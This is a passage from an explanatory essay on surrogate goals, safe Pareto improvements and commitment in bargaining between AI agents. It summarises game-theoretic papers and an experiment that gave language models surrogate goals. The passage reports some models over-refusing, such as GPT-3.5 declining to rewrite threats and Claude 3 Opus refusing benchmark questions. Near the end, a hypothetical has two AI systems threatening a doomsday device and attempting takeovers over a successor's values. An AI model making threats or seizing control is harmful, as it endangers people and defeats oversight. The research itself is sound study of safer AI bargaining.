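The argument for committing early is that the opponent then has to adapt. In the example, a system gets 60 percent if the other sees its fixed demand in time, and the one that waited gets 40. If the other side will commit anyway, committing first is worthwhile as long as it succeeds more than two thirds of the time, because 60 × 2/3 = 40. If neither side would otherwise commit and they would split evenly, it has to succeed more than five sixths of the time. A policy of refusing threats also has to be in place early, since it can't deter someone who has already taken a hostage.

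The argument for waiting is that a principal that commits early knows less than it will later. It may demand more than the opponent can accept, or overlook that the opponent has already committed. It may also rule out a better arrangement it hasn't thought of yet, such as one that moves threats to a harmless target. The risk is greater when an AI system binds a more capable successor, because the less competent system then decides for the more competent one. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AI systems, or the people directing them, will hastily make crude commitments. It plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering better alternatives.

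Waiting can also be risky, according to the agenda. If an opponent is less willing to agree to a mutually beneficial arrangement after one side has moved, a principal that waits too long may lose the chance to propose it. Training AI systems to put off every commitment could therefore delay the useful ones too.

A principal can reduce the conflict by committing early to something narrow, such as never paying in response to threats, and leaving all other bargaining to her agent. She would then need a way to tell a threat from a hard bargain. A buyer who says he will buy another house unless the price falls isn't making a threat in the sense used here, because buying elsewhere would serve him if she refused. Someone who says he will damage the house unless she pays him is making a threat, because doing the damage would only leave him worse off. To apply this test, she has to know what the other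 side would gain or lose by acting, and in less obvious cases she may need the agent's judgement for that.

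## Surrogate goals: fixing the stakes and delegating the bargaining

A principal can give her agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that means nothing to her but that the agent protects as seriously as her real interests. She fixes only what is at stake, and the agent still decides whether to pay, when to call a bluff and how hard to bargain. If she instead bound herself never to pay in response to threats, the agent could no longer decide whether to pay. A threatener can get just as much by threatening the surrogate goal, and if he carries out that threat, he does her no harm.

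A surrogate goal helps the target only when bargaining fails. In the earlier example, she lost 10 by paying and 50 if a threatener carried out the threat. An agent that misread one threat in ten paid 58 of every 100 threateners and wrongly refused 6, so she lost 580 + 300 = 880. If all 100 had threatened a surrogate goal and the agent had responded in the same way, carrying out the 6 refused threats would not have harmed her, and she would have lost 580. She would still have made every payment, so a surrogate goal would not help her if the agent never refused a real threat.

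Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of research on the subject. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

### The platinum sphere

In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. To avoid this, Alice makes herself strongly want there to be no platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If she minds the sphere enough, Bob can threaten to make one instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she will still be alive.

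People can't easily give themselves new goals, although Baumann suggests that anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book may work a little like a surrogate goal. He had AI systems in mind. If a system controls valuable resources and has learned what people care about, another system might threaten people to extort those resources. The first system's developers could give it a surrogate goal from the start.

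The surrogate goal shouldn't affect what Alice does when nobody is threatening her. Platinum spheres of that exact size don't occur in nature, so she won't waste effort preventing them. She could also mind the sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. But she would then need a reliable way to recognise threats, and Baumann expects that distinguishing them from offers of trade will be quite difficult.

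The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the real one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could attack both goals with one death threat. Even if the goals are unrelated, he may threaten both at once to maximize the pressure on her. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as disliking spheres more the larger they are. Bob can then increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere, so he has less reason to threaten her life as well.

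Finally, the change should make threatening Alice neither more nor less attractive, which Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. Death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres aren't, so the new goal could attract more threats. If the sphere were too expensive, Bob would go on threatening her life. People who lose by the change might punish her for it to discourage others. They would aim the punishment at her life, since that is what she cares about when she decides whether to make the change. Neutrality is hard to maintain because the cost of making a sphere depends on mining technology and the demand for platinum. A better surrogate goal would become easier or harder to threaten whenever the original did.

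Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. Bob may then prefer a death threat, because it pressures the whole family, while a threat involving a sphere pressures only Alice. The family could avoid this problem by sharing a surrogate goal, but people whose interests overlap only partly might not want to share one, because they could lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted somebody else.

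Alice also has to keep the surrogate goal. Because she now really minds the sphere, she has a reason to protect this goal with another surrogate goal, or to drop it so that nobody can threaten it. Yudkowsky thought this defeated the idea. Baumann thinks she can solve the problem by committing not to change her goals again, though he admits it isn't clear how. So a surrogate goal leaves the bargaining open but still depends on a commitment.

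### Pretending to hold the goal

Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes Alice's goals are, and that belief could be false. Baumann therefore asks whether Alice could just pretend to care about the sphere.

| | Bob believes that she cares about the sphere | Bob doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| She really cares | He threatens the sphere, and she may pay | He threatens her life, as before |
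| She is pretending | He threatens the sphere, and she ignores him | He threatens her life, as before |

Judged by her original goals, Alice does at least as well in both columns by pretending to have the surrogate goal as by really having it, so Bob has reason to doubt her. If she does have the goal and he doubts it, she is no worse off than without it, because she still responds to threats against her life as she always did.

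Even a little doubt about whether the surrogate goal is real can lead Bob to keep threatening the original goal. Suppose that he has bound himself to carry out his threats, that carrying one out costs him 5, and that the agent pays 10 in response to 60 percent of serious threats. Threatening the original goal earns him 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average. Now suppose he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the surrogate goal is fake, in which case the agent will never pay to protect it. Threatening the surrogate goal then earns him 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1 on average, so he threatens the original goal. He would switch only if the surrogate threat cost him about 3 or less to carry out.

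The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda allows for this kind of compensation. Under it, the target can keep her preferences as long as she is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against her real goal that costs somewhat more to carry out. In the example, she would treat a surrogate threat that costs 3 like an original threat that costs 5. If the surrogate goal is perfectly credible, a tiny difference in cost is enough.

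Alice can't easily prove through her behaviour that she holds the goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that people usually infer what others value from what they do, for example that someone who often avoids danger wants to live. But a good surrogate goal has no effect on ordinary behaviour, so Bob never sees Alice act on it. She could spend money on preventing spheres to convince him, but by her original standards that money would be wasted. Once she has the goal, she also has a reason to hide it, since nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about. Baumann therefore thinks she should announce the change before she makes it. Developers might avoid the problem by building AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect, or an opponent might learn an agent's goals by simulating it accurately.

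### When the threatener knows his own costs

Alice may not know which threat is easier for Bob. The death threat may be riskier for most people but easy for someone with the right contacts. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener who knows how difficult or risky each threat would be for him, while the target knows only how this varies.

In this model a threatener may even gain by carrying out a threat, for example because it builds his reputation. If the target loses 10 by paying and 50 if he carries out the threat, she should pay only when there is more than a 20 percent chance that he will do so. If the chance is 15 percent, she refuses every time and loses 7.5 on average, which is less than she would lose by paying, but he still carries out some threats. A surrogate goal could prevent the losses from those threats, even when her agent makes no mistakes.

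The threatener picks the threat he would lose less by carrying out. The target can move more threats to the surrogate goal by reducing his loss from attacking it, but this weakens her bargaining position. Baumann assumes that the two sides settle so that each gains equally compared with a carried-out threat, which means she pays half a unit more for every unit his loss falls. If she would lose 50 and he would lose 5, she pays 22.5. If he would lose only 3, she pays 23.5.

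Suppose that bargaining fails one time in ten and the threatener then carries out his threat, and that the target loses 50 if he attacks her real goal. Suppose also that the cost of each kind of threat follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Baumann's formulas then give the following averages per threat.

| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average | Threats that move to the surrogate goal | Harm avoided | Extra concessions | Net gain |
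|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 92% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The target should make the surrogate goal easier to attack, but only up to a point. Her gain from it also depends on how harmful the original threat is. If that threat would harm her by 5 instead of 50, a surrogate threat of equal average cost would avoid 0.25 of harm but add 0.28 in concessions, so she would do better without the surrogate goal.

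### Two parliaments and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the idea into a general theory. Its main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, separated by a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, either with or without an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands with an army | Bobbesia refrains with an army | Bobbesia demands without an army | Bobbesia refrains without an army |
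|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand with an army | −3 / −3 | 2 / 0 | 5 / −5 | 5 / −5 |
| Refrain with an army | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 5 / −5 | 5 / −5 |
| Demand without an army | −5 / 5 | −5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Refrain without an army | −5 / 5 | −5 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. The parliaments can give their commissions public, binding instructions, but the commissions can't make commitments of their own. This is the hard case from earlier, in which two principals can commit but their skilled agents can't.

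If the parliaments just tell the commissions to do their best, both will raise an army, which is better for each country whatever the other does. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left of the table, which form a game of Chicken. Both countries may demand the desert and go to war, one may back down, or both may refrain from demanding it. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments can't say how likely each outcome is. The parliaments could agree that both countries will refrain, which would give each a payoff of 1, but a parliament that expects its commission to win the desert and get 2 would refuse.

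They can do better by instructing both commissions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. A parliament could enforce the second instruction by paying its commission according to this table.

| Aliceland's commission | Bobbesia's commission demands | Bobbesia's commission refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3 / −3 | 2 / 0 |
| Refrain | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

The commissions now face the same numbers as in the game with armies, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without an army, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

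Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game. The parliaments don't need to know how likely war is or which commission bargains better. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in sixteen. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If war had been certain, they would raise it by 4.

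### What the guarantee assumes

The result depends on two assumptions about the agents. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such an action wouldn't change how they play. This lets the parliaments reduce the first table to its top left corner. The second is that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Payoffs differ only in scale if multiplying all of a player's payoffs in one game by a positive number and adding a constant gives that player's payoffs in the other. The second assumption lets the parliaments match each outcome with armies to one without them.

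The first assumption may fail if the commissions can make commitments of their own or will meet repeatedly. For example, they might keep a promise not to raise armies so that the other side does the same next time. Under the second, the names of the actions don't matter, but as Schelling argued, people often use names and context to coordinate. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that affects the decision.

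Human commissions might also fear a pay cut less than a war, even if the two tables contain the same numbers. They would then demand the desert more often in the new game. A clash would still be harmless, but a country that would have won 2 might get only 1, so the change would no longer be safe.

Each parliament also has to make its instructions conditional on the other's. If only Aliceland gave up its army, Bobbesia could send one and Aliceland would get −5. Each parliament can therefore tell its commission to play the harmless game if the other country's instructions are analogous, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that tries to cheat then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can support any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, provided each principal's default payoff is at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

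### When only one side changes its instructions

Sometimes a principal can make such an improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, a principal and an opponent each own a robot. Each robot chooses which of two projects to work on, and the two share a resource that the opponent's robot manages. The principal's robot can steal from the resource, and the opponent's robot can control access to it or leave access free. The principal's payoff is listed first.

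| Principal's robot | Controlled access, project 1 | Controlled access, project 2 | Free access, project 1 | Free access, project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals, project 1 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Steals, project 2 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Doesn't steal, project 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| Doesn't steal, project 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 3 |

Stealing is always better for the principal, so her robot steals. The opponent's robot expects this and controls access, which leaves both owners in the top left corner. If she forbade stealing, the opponent's robot would allow free access. But her robot would then face payoffs of 3, 3, 2 and 5 instead of 2, 1, 1 and 4, so the two robots might settle on projects differently.

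She therefore also tells her robot to value the four outcomes in the bottom right corner at 2, 1, 1 and 4. The opponent's payoffs there are each 1 higher than in the top left, so he doesn't need to change anything. The robots now face a game of the same form as before and should choose the same projects. Outcomes that would have paid 2 / 4 and 4 / 2 now pay 3 / 5 and 5 / 3. The two outcomes that would have paid 1 / 1 now pay 3 / 2 and 2 / 2.

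The principal could also commit her robot to project 2 without stealing, and she would get 5 if the opponent gave his best reply. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that he might resist such pressure out of a sense of fairness or to protect his reputation. With the safe improvement, she gives up only the option to steal and leaves the choice of project to the robots.

### Promises the other side can check

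The parliaments can see whether the other country has raised an army, but they can't easily see what its commission is trying to achieve. Suppose Aliceland publicly pays its commission by the second table but secretly tells it that a clash of demands doesn't matter. The commission then does best to demand the desert every time. Demanding it gets Aliceland 1 rather than 0 if Bobbesia's commission also demands it, and 2 rather than 1 if Bobbesia's commission doesn't.

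Bobbesia has the same reason to cheat. If both cheat, both commissions always demand the desert and each country gets 1. This is better than war, but worse for a country that would have won 2 under the original instructions. The countries are in the same position as the firms whose owners could secretly drop a manager's bonus.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, observe that making an agent's altered goals credible seems to require a detailed view of how it decides. They think such a view is unavailable when people with a stake in the outcome decide in their own heads. They therefore look for safe Pareto improvements that use only promises an outsider can check afterwards from the players' actions. A court or a concern for reputation could enforce such promises.

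In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or just by announcing the claim. Claiming all of it is always worse than announcing a claim to the disputed part, so by default the countries claim only that part. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

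The countries agree to settle the outcome with a "token game". Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect in themselves, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery for each combination of words.

| What the papers say | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it | What the countries have promised to do |
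|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2 / 2 | 3.2 / 3.2 | Announce partial claims with probability 0.2; otherwise both claim everything, and a fair coin picks the one that sends its navy |
| Navy, announcement | 5 / 0 | 5 / 2 | Both claim everything; the first sends its navy with probability 2/3, and otherwise the second does |
| Navy, navy | −10 / −10 | −4 / −4 | Announce partial claims or fight over the disputed part, with equal probability |

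Each payoff with the agreement is 0.6 times the payoff without it, plus 2. The token game therefore has the same form as the original, so the countries should write what they would otherwise have done. Neither ever does worse. If they toss a coin together and both watch the result, each can see whether the other keeps its promise. Nobody has to inspect anyone's motives, and the countries can make the choices themselves or delegate them to any agent they like. But war remains possible, and a country that has just lost the lottery would have to accept the loss or, in the worst case, fight a war it would rather avoid.

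A simpler promise is to give up an action. In another example from the paper, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each can make a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can add loopholes, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but is less flexible. If Alice can credibly promise not to use loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. For every pair of demands, each then gets exactly 1 more than with loopholes and a simple contract. The promise covers only the loopholes, so the two can haggle as before.

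A weakness of this example is that the improvement relies on Bob accepting the flexible contract when he has nothing to lose by it. Once Alice has given up loopholes, his payoffs are the same with either contract. If he still insists on the simple one, he gains 1 and Alice loses 1 compared with the original outcome.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can prove what they would have done without any agreement. The two parliaments, for example, could promise that if both commissions would have chosen war, both will send unarmed leaders instead. If every player can give this proof and they all make the promise together, a safe improvement exists whenever the original game might end in an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. But to prove what they would have done, the players must again reveal how they make decisions.

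It is still unclear how much an opponent has to verify about a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether the opponent must know exactly how the agent would have responded to commitments nobody made. It may be enough to check that the agent has the new goal and that the principal has fully handed over the bargaining.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if the principal adopts it before she makes any other bargaining commitments. A principal who knows that failed bargaining will harm only the surrogate goal has little to lose from a clash, so she may set her demands too high. An agent that already holds the goal does have something to lose, so it lacks this reason to raise its demands.

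### Choosing a game without predicting the result

A principal may also be able to choose the game her agent plays, for example by deciding which market it enters or which procedure it uses to settle a dispute. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies how she could compare two games when she can't predict the result of either.

They give an example with three games of Chicken. The first includes an action that is always worse than another, and the second leaves it out. The third has the same form as the second, but each payoff x becomes 2x + 4. If the agents ignore the worse action, they play the first two games alike, and if they treat games of the same form alike, they play the last two alike. The principal can therefore match each outcome of the first game to one in the third. In the desert game without the unarmed options, for example,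 the payoffs −3, 0, 1 and 2 would become −2, 4, 6 and 8. Every outcome would be better for both players, so the principal could recommend the new game without knowing who would back down.

The 2025 paper also drops the requirement that everyone benefit. Suppose each of the principal's payoffs x becomes 2x + 4, while each of the opponent's falls by 1. The game still has the same form, so the agents should make the same choices. Whatever happens, she is better off and he is worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe improvement with respect to her preferences. It might help someone who designs an auction for profit and can't tell which of several equilibria the bidders will reach.

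Many pairs of games don't allow such a comparison. For example, to choose between Chicken and a sure payment of $5 to each player, the principal still has to guess what would happen in Chicken. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that working out which comparisons are possible is computationally hard if she may make any assumptions about how the games correspond. With natural assumptions such as the two above, she can find every safe improvement that follows from them by repeatedly applying a few simple rules, for example by linking one game to a third through a second.

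### Giving language models a surrogate goal

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money as the models would to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener the same amount.

GPT-4 drafted the 101 test scenarios, and the researchers checked and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threat was to do something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers collected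 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the models would give in.

At first, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Getting either kind to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones would have proved little, so the researchers told the models to ignore harmless threats and give in to highly effective ones. These instructions partly produced the behaviour the researchers then tried to copy.

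They compared three main methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. One was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, which they tried only on GPT-3.5. They trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats with answers that a model had given to the matching ordinary threats. Fine-tuning worked better with GPT-3.5's own answers than with those of the stronger GPT-4.

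In the third method, the model first checked whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If so, it replaced that threat with the matching ordinary one. It then answered the rewritten text in a new session that didn't mention surrogate goals. The new session matters because a model may be less likely to give in when its prompt shows that the threat is harmless. If the model detects and replaces the threat perfectly, it is certain to answer the surrogate threat as it would the ordinary one.

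Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

The researchers also checked whether the models started protecting money when nobody was making a threat. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash. The figures below are rough conversions from squared differences.

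| Method | Change in the model's decisions without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning, with the simple prompt | about 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt changed responses to ordinary threats. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of the tests, apparently because the model more often refused to answer, although GPT-4's scores didn't fall. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it combined a close match with the fewest side effects.

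These models were already old when the paper appeared, as the fine-tuning dates from April 2024, two years earlier. The simple prompt's poor results may not apply to newer models, which could be better at following an unfamiliar instruction. The refusals by GPT-3.5 may also be specific to that model. The case for separate sessions is less likely to become outdated, because it depends on what information the model has when it answers.

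The scenarios also left out much of what happens in real bargaining. The models could only give in or refuse, but a real business might answer negative advertisements with its own campaign, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. The experiment shows that a model can treat the two kinds of threat alike, but because it involved no real threateners, it can't show whether they would believe this and switch to the harmless kind.

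The three-step method might be easier to verify than a goal inside a trained model, because its owner could show an opponent the code that runs the steps. But the owner would still have to commit to using the same code in the real negotiation, as with a network that an opponent tests in advance.

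## Why choose a surrogate goal over a harder commitment

A surrogate goal protects a principal only if she can bind her agent to it. If she can do that, she could also bind the agent to make a tough demand or to refuse every threat, so she needs a reason to choose the surrogate goal.

The theory of safe Pareto improvements doesn't by itself give a reason to choose a surrogate goal over a harder commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare such improvements only with plain delegation, and some other commitment might be better than either. Oesterheld raises this problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarizes his question as why anyone would choose the improvement over a third option.

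In the desert dispute, the harmless instructions give each country 1 on average if each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time. Suppose that Aliceland's parliament instead orders its commission to demand the desert with an army, whatever Bobbesia does. Aliceland gets 2 if Bobbesia gives way and −3 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that Bobbesia gives way, Aliceland gets 5p − 3 on average, which is more than 1 when p is above 80 percent. If both parliaments are that confident and give the order at the same time, the two countries go to war.

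The parliaments' conditional instructions make the harmless game an equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium for Aliceland to demand the desert and Bobbesia to give way. The harmless arrangement would therefore last once both countries expected it, but this doesn't explain why they should expect it.

Someone who receives threats has a similar choice. In the earlier example, the target did better being bound to refuse than relying on the agent if fewer than 18 percent of threateners would threaten it anyway and then carry out the threat. With a surrogate goal, the target loses less by relying on the agent, so the limit falls to about 12 percent. This weakens the case for being bound to refuse but doesn't remove it.

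### Adopting the goal before deciding the rest

The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions one of Oesterheld's answers, which he calls decision factorization. The principal splits her choice in two, first adopting the surrogate goal and only then deciding whether to make any other commitment.

The split lets the target compare her losses with and without a surrogate goal under the same policy for handling threats. Suppose she hasn't yet decided whether to let her agent judge each threat or to bind it to refuse. If the agent judges, the surrogate goal reduces her loss, as before. If the agent must refuse and 10 of every 100 threateners act anyway, she loses 500 without a surrogate goal, and less with one if any of the 10 attack the surrogate goal instead. She does at least as well with the surrogate goal in both cases, so she can adopt it now and decide about refusal later. She doesn't have to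 choose between the surrogate goal and the harder commitment.

This reasoning assumes that adopting the goal doesn't worsen the principal's later options. An opponent might commit to a demand while she is adopting it. Making a clash harmless may also make a tough demand less effective. If neither country has an army, Bobbesia has no reason to fear a clash over the desert, and so no reason to give way, unless its own commission still treats the clash as a war, which Aliceland can't arrange alone.

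### The caravan and the bandits

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the basic idea as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were as harmful as before. Vojta Kovařík, who raised objections to surrogate goals in 2021, doubts that people will often keep that commitment. Once they know that conflict is less harmful, they have a reason to resist more threats, or to make threats they would not have risked before.

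In his example, a merchant sends a caravan with $10 worth of goods through a forest where bandits live. Feeding the caravan costs $1, and so does feeding the bandits, unless they leave the caravan alone and forage. If the bandits ambush the caravan with guns and it gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides share the rest. If it resists, the goods are lost and people on both sides get hurt. Now suppose the bandits could also come unarmed, in which case nothing gets trampled and nobody gets hurt. The table gives the merchant's payoff first.

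| | Bandits come with guns | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2 / −2 | 9 / −1 |

If the bandits leave the caravan alone, the merchant gets 9 and they get 0. By default they come with guns and the caravan gives in, so each side gets 3.

Suppose the caravan promises to respond to unarmed bandits exactly as it would to armed ones. The bandits then gain 1 by leaving their guns at home, and the merchant gains as well. The promise is a safe Pareto improvement because both sides are better off whether the caravan gives in or resists.

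But the merchant chooses that policy. When he learns that the bandits now come unarmed, he can earn 9 instead of 4 by ordering the caravan to resist. The bandits then get −1, although they had 3 before anyone thought of the improvement. If they can give up robbery and earn 1 by farming, they will.

That may seem a good result, since the losers are bandits. Kovařík therefore changes the story so that the people in the forest are rangers who keep it clear of monsters. Without them, the merchant would lose 1 on each trip. If the caravan refuses to pay the rangers, they leave and earn 1 elsewhere. The merchant then closes the route and gets 0, whereas both sides had 3 when the rangers carried guns.

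This can happen without anyone planning it. In Kovařík's evolutionary version, many caravans and bands meet at random, each with a fixed strategy, and the strategies that earn more become more common. Unarmed bands always earn 1 more than armed ones against the same caravans, so they spread. If a share u of bands is unarmed, a caravan that resists earns 11u − 2 on average and one that gives in earns 3 + u. Resisting earns more once over half of the bands are unarmed. When more than 60 percent of caravans resist, an unarmed band would do better to farm. A company could start the same process just by keeping the AI negotiators that earned the most money.

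The result depends on the setting. If the same merchant and bandits meet repeatedly, the bandits can threaten to bring their guns back. Resisting once gains the merchant 5, but a return to guns then loses him 1 on every later trip, so he should keep giving in if he expects more than five later trips. If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant gives his orders, they will keep their guns, because an armed demand makes the caravan give in. Each side then gets 3, and the improvement is lost.

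### Promising to treat toy guns as real ones

One reply to Kovařík is that the caravan doesn't need an agreement with the bandits. It can promise on its own to treat toy guns as real ones. Anyone hit by a foam dart will lie down and play dead until the robbery is over, and the caravan will resist toy guns exactly as often as real ones. The bandits may as well switch, since toy guns are cheaper and most robbers would rather not kill anyone. If they keep their real guns, the caravan is no worse off than before. (The promise protects people's lives but not the goods, because the bandits want the goods for themselves.)

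This reply shows that one side can start the arrangement, but the promise as stated is too weak. The caravan could keep it by always resisting, since it would then treat toy guns like real ones. To reassure the bandits, the merchant must also promise that the caravan will resist only as often as it would have if toy guns had never been an option. Kovařík accepted that this stronger promise would solve the problem, but he didn't see how anyone could make it, because a world without toy guns might have gone so differently that nobody can say what the caravan would have done. He thought the promise more realistic for a single dominant AI system than for people and companies who keep sending out new agents.

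However, a merchant could earn a reputation for keeping the stronger promise. Bandits would then use toy guns on his caravans and real guns on everyone else's, and he would do better than his competitors. For this to work, the bandits must be able to tell that he hasn't become more stubborn. They can easily see that he has made a promise, but it is much harder for them to find out how often his caravans would have resisted without it.

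The merchant doesn't have to match the old rate exactly, though, because toy guns are harmless. Suppose his caravans resist 30 percent of armed demands, which leaves the bandits with 1.5 on average. The bandits would get the same from toy guns if the caravans resisted half the time. They will therefore switch as long as the caravans resist toy guns less often than that and they expect the caravans to keep resisting real guns at the old rate.

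Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew the sides must not change their behaviour in other ways, and that this is possible in some situations. Suppose two people send lawyers to negotiate for them. They sign contracts that pay each lawyer according to how well he does in the harmless version of the game, and agree to pay nothing else. Even if the lawyers know that their clients don't care about toy guns, a lawyer has no reason to listen when his client begs him never to give in.

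The contracts fix how the lawyers behave once hired, but a client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer because a clash would now be harmless. Oesterheld conceded this, but thought it less of a problem if people use their regular lawyers or can't easily tell which lawyers are aggressive. Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realize. They disagree largely about how often the principal can influence the bargaining before she delegates it. Kovařík's objection is strong when the principal keeps choosing and adjusting her agents, but weak when one agent with fixed incentives handles a single dispute.

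### A program that keeps its demands

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) take up both problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments, which couldn't say how likely a war was, the players in this paper assign probabilities to what the others might do, and each chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The paper examines when each player would prefer to join such a scheme.

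The players act through programs that can read one another. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems, A and B, are negotiating over whose values to build into a more powerful successor. They simultaneously submit programs to a central server. A would have submitted "demand 50 percent, no matter what". B would have submitted "demand 80 percent, and trigger a doomsday device if the other side refuses". The demands add up to 130 percent, so B's program would set off the device.

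Each system can instead submit a renegotiation program, which runs as follows.

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows the original plan, so B's still triggers the device.
2. If the other program is one too, it makes the same demand as before, 50 percent for A and 80 percent for B.
3. If the demands are incompatible, it proposes a replacement for the conflict. In the example, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices.
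4. If the proposals match, both sides carry out the replacement. Otherwise, the original conflict goes ahead.

The two systems still fight for control, so this is hardly a happy ending, but nobody triggers the device.

This also suggests an answer to Oesterheld's question about harder commitments. The renegotiation program improves on the very tough demand B was already bound to, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's improvements start from plain delegation. If a renegotiation step can improve on any original plan, a principal doesn't have to choose between renegotiation and a harder commitment, because she can add the step to the hardest commitment that seems worthwhile.

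The proposals in the third step might not match. A might propose an even split as the replacement while B proposes 80 percent for itself, so their demands would still be incompatible. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' full scheme, each side therefore submits a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for both sides.

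Under the paper's assumptions, this guarantees that no player ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything to the others. Suppose each percent of influence over the successor is worth 1, and the doomsday device would leave each side with −100. Conceding everything gives a side 0, so the guarantee rules out −100, although both sides might still end up with nothing. If an attempted takeover would leave each side with −30 on average, the replacement in the example is not good enough, and the programs would have to agree on something better, such as not building the successor at all.

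A more generous fallback would tempt the other side to refuse good offers. Suppose A would accept a replacement that gives B 30. If A demands 80 percent, B gets 20 by agreeing but 30 by refusing and waiting for the replacement. If the replacement gives B no more than conceding everything would, B never gains by provoking a conflict to get it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no better guarantee follows from their assumptions.

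### What each side has to believe

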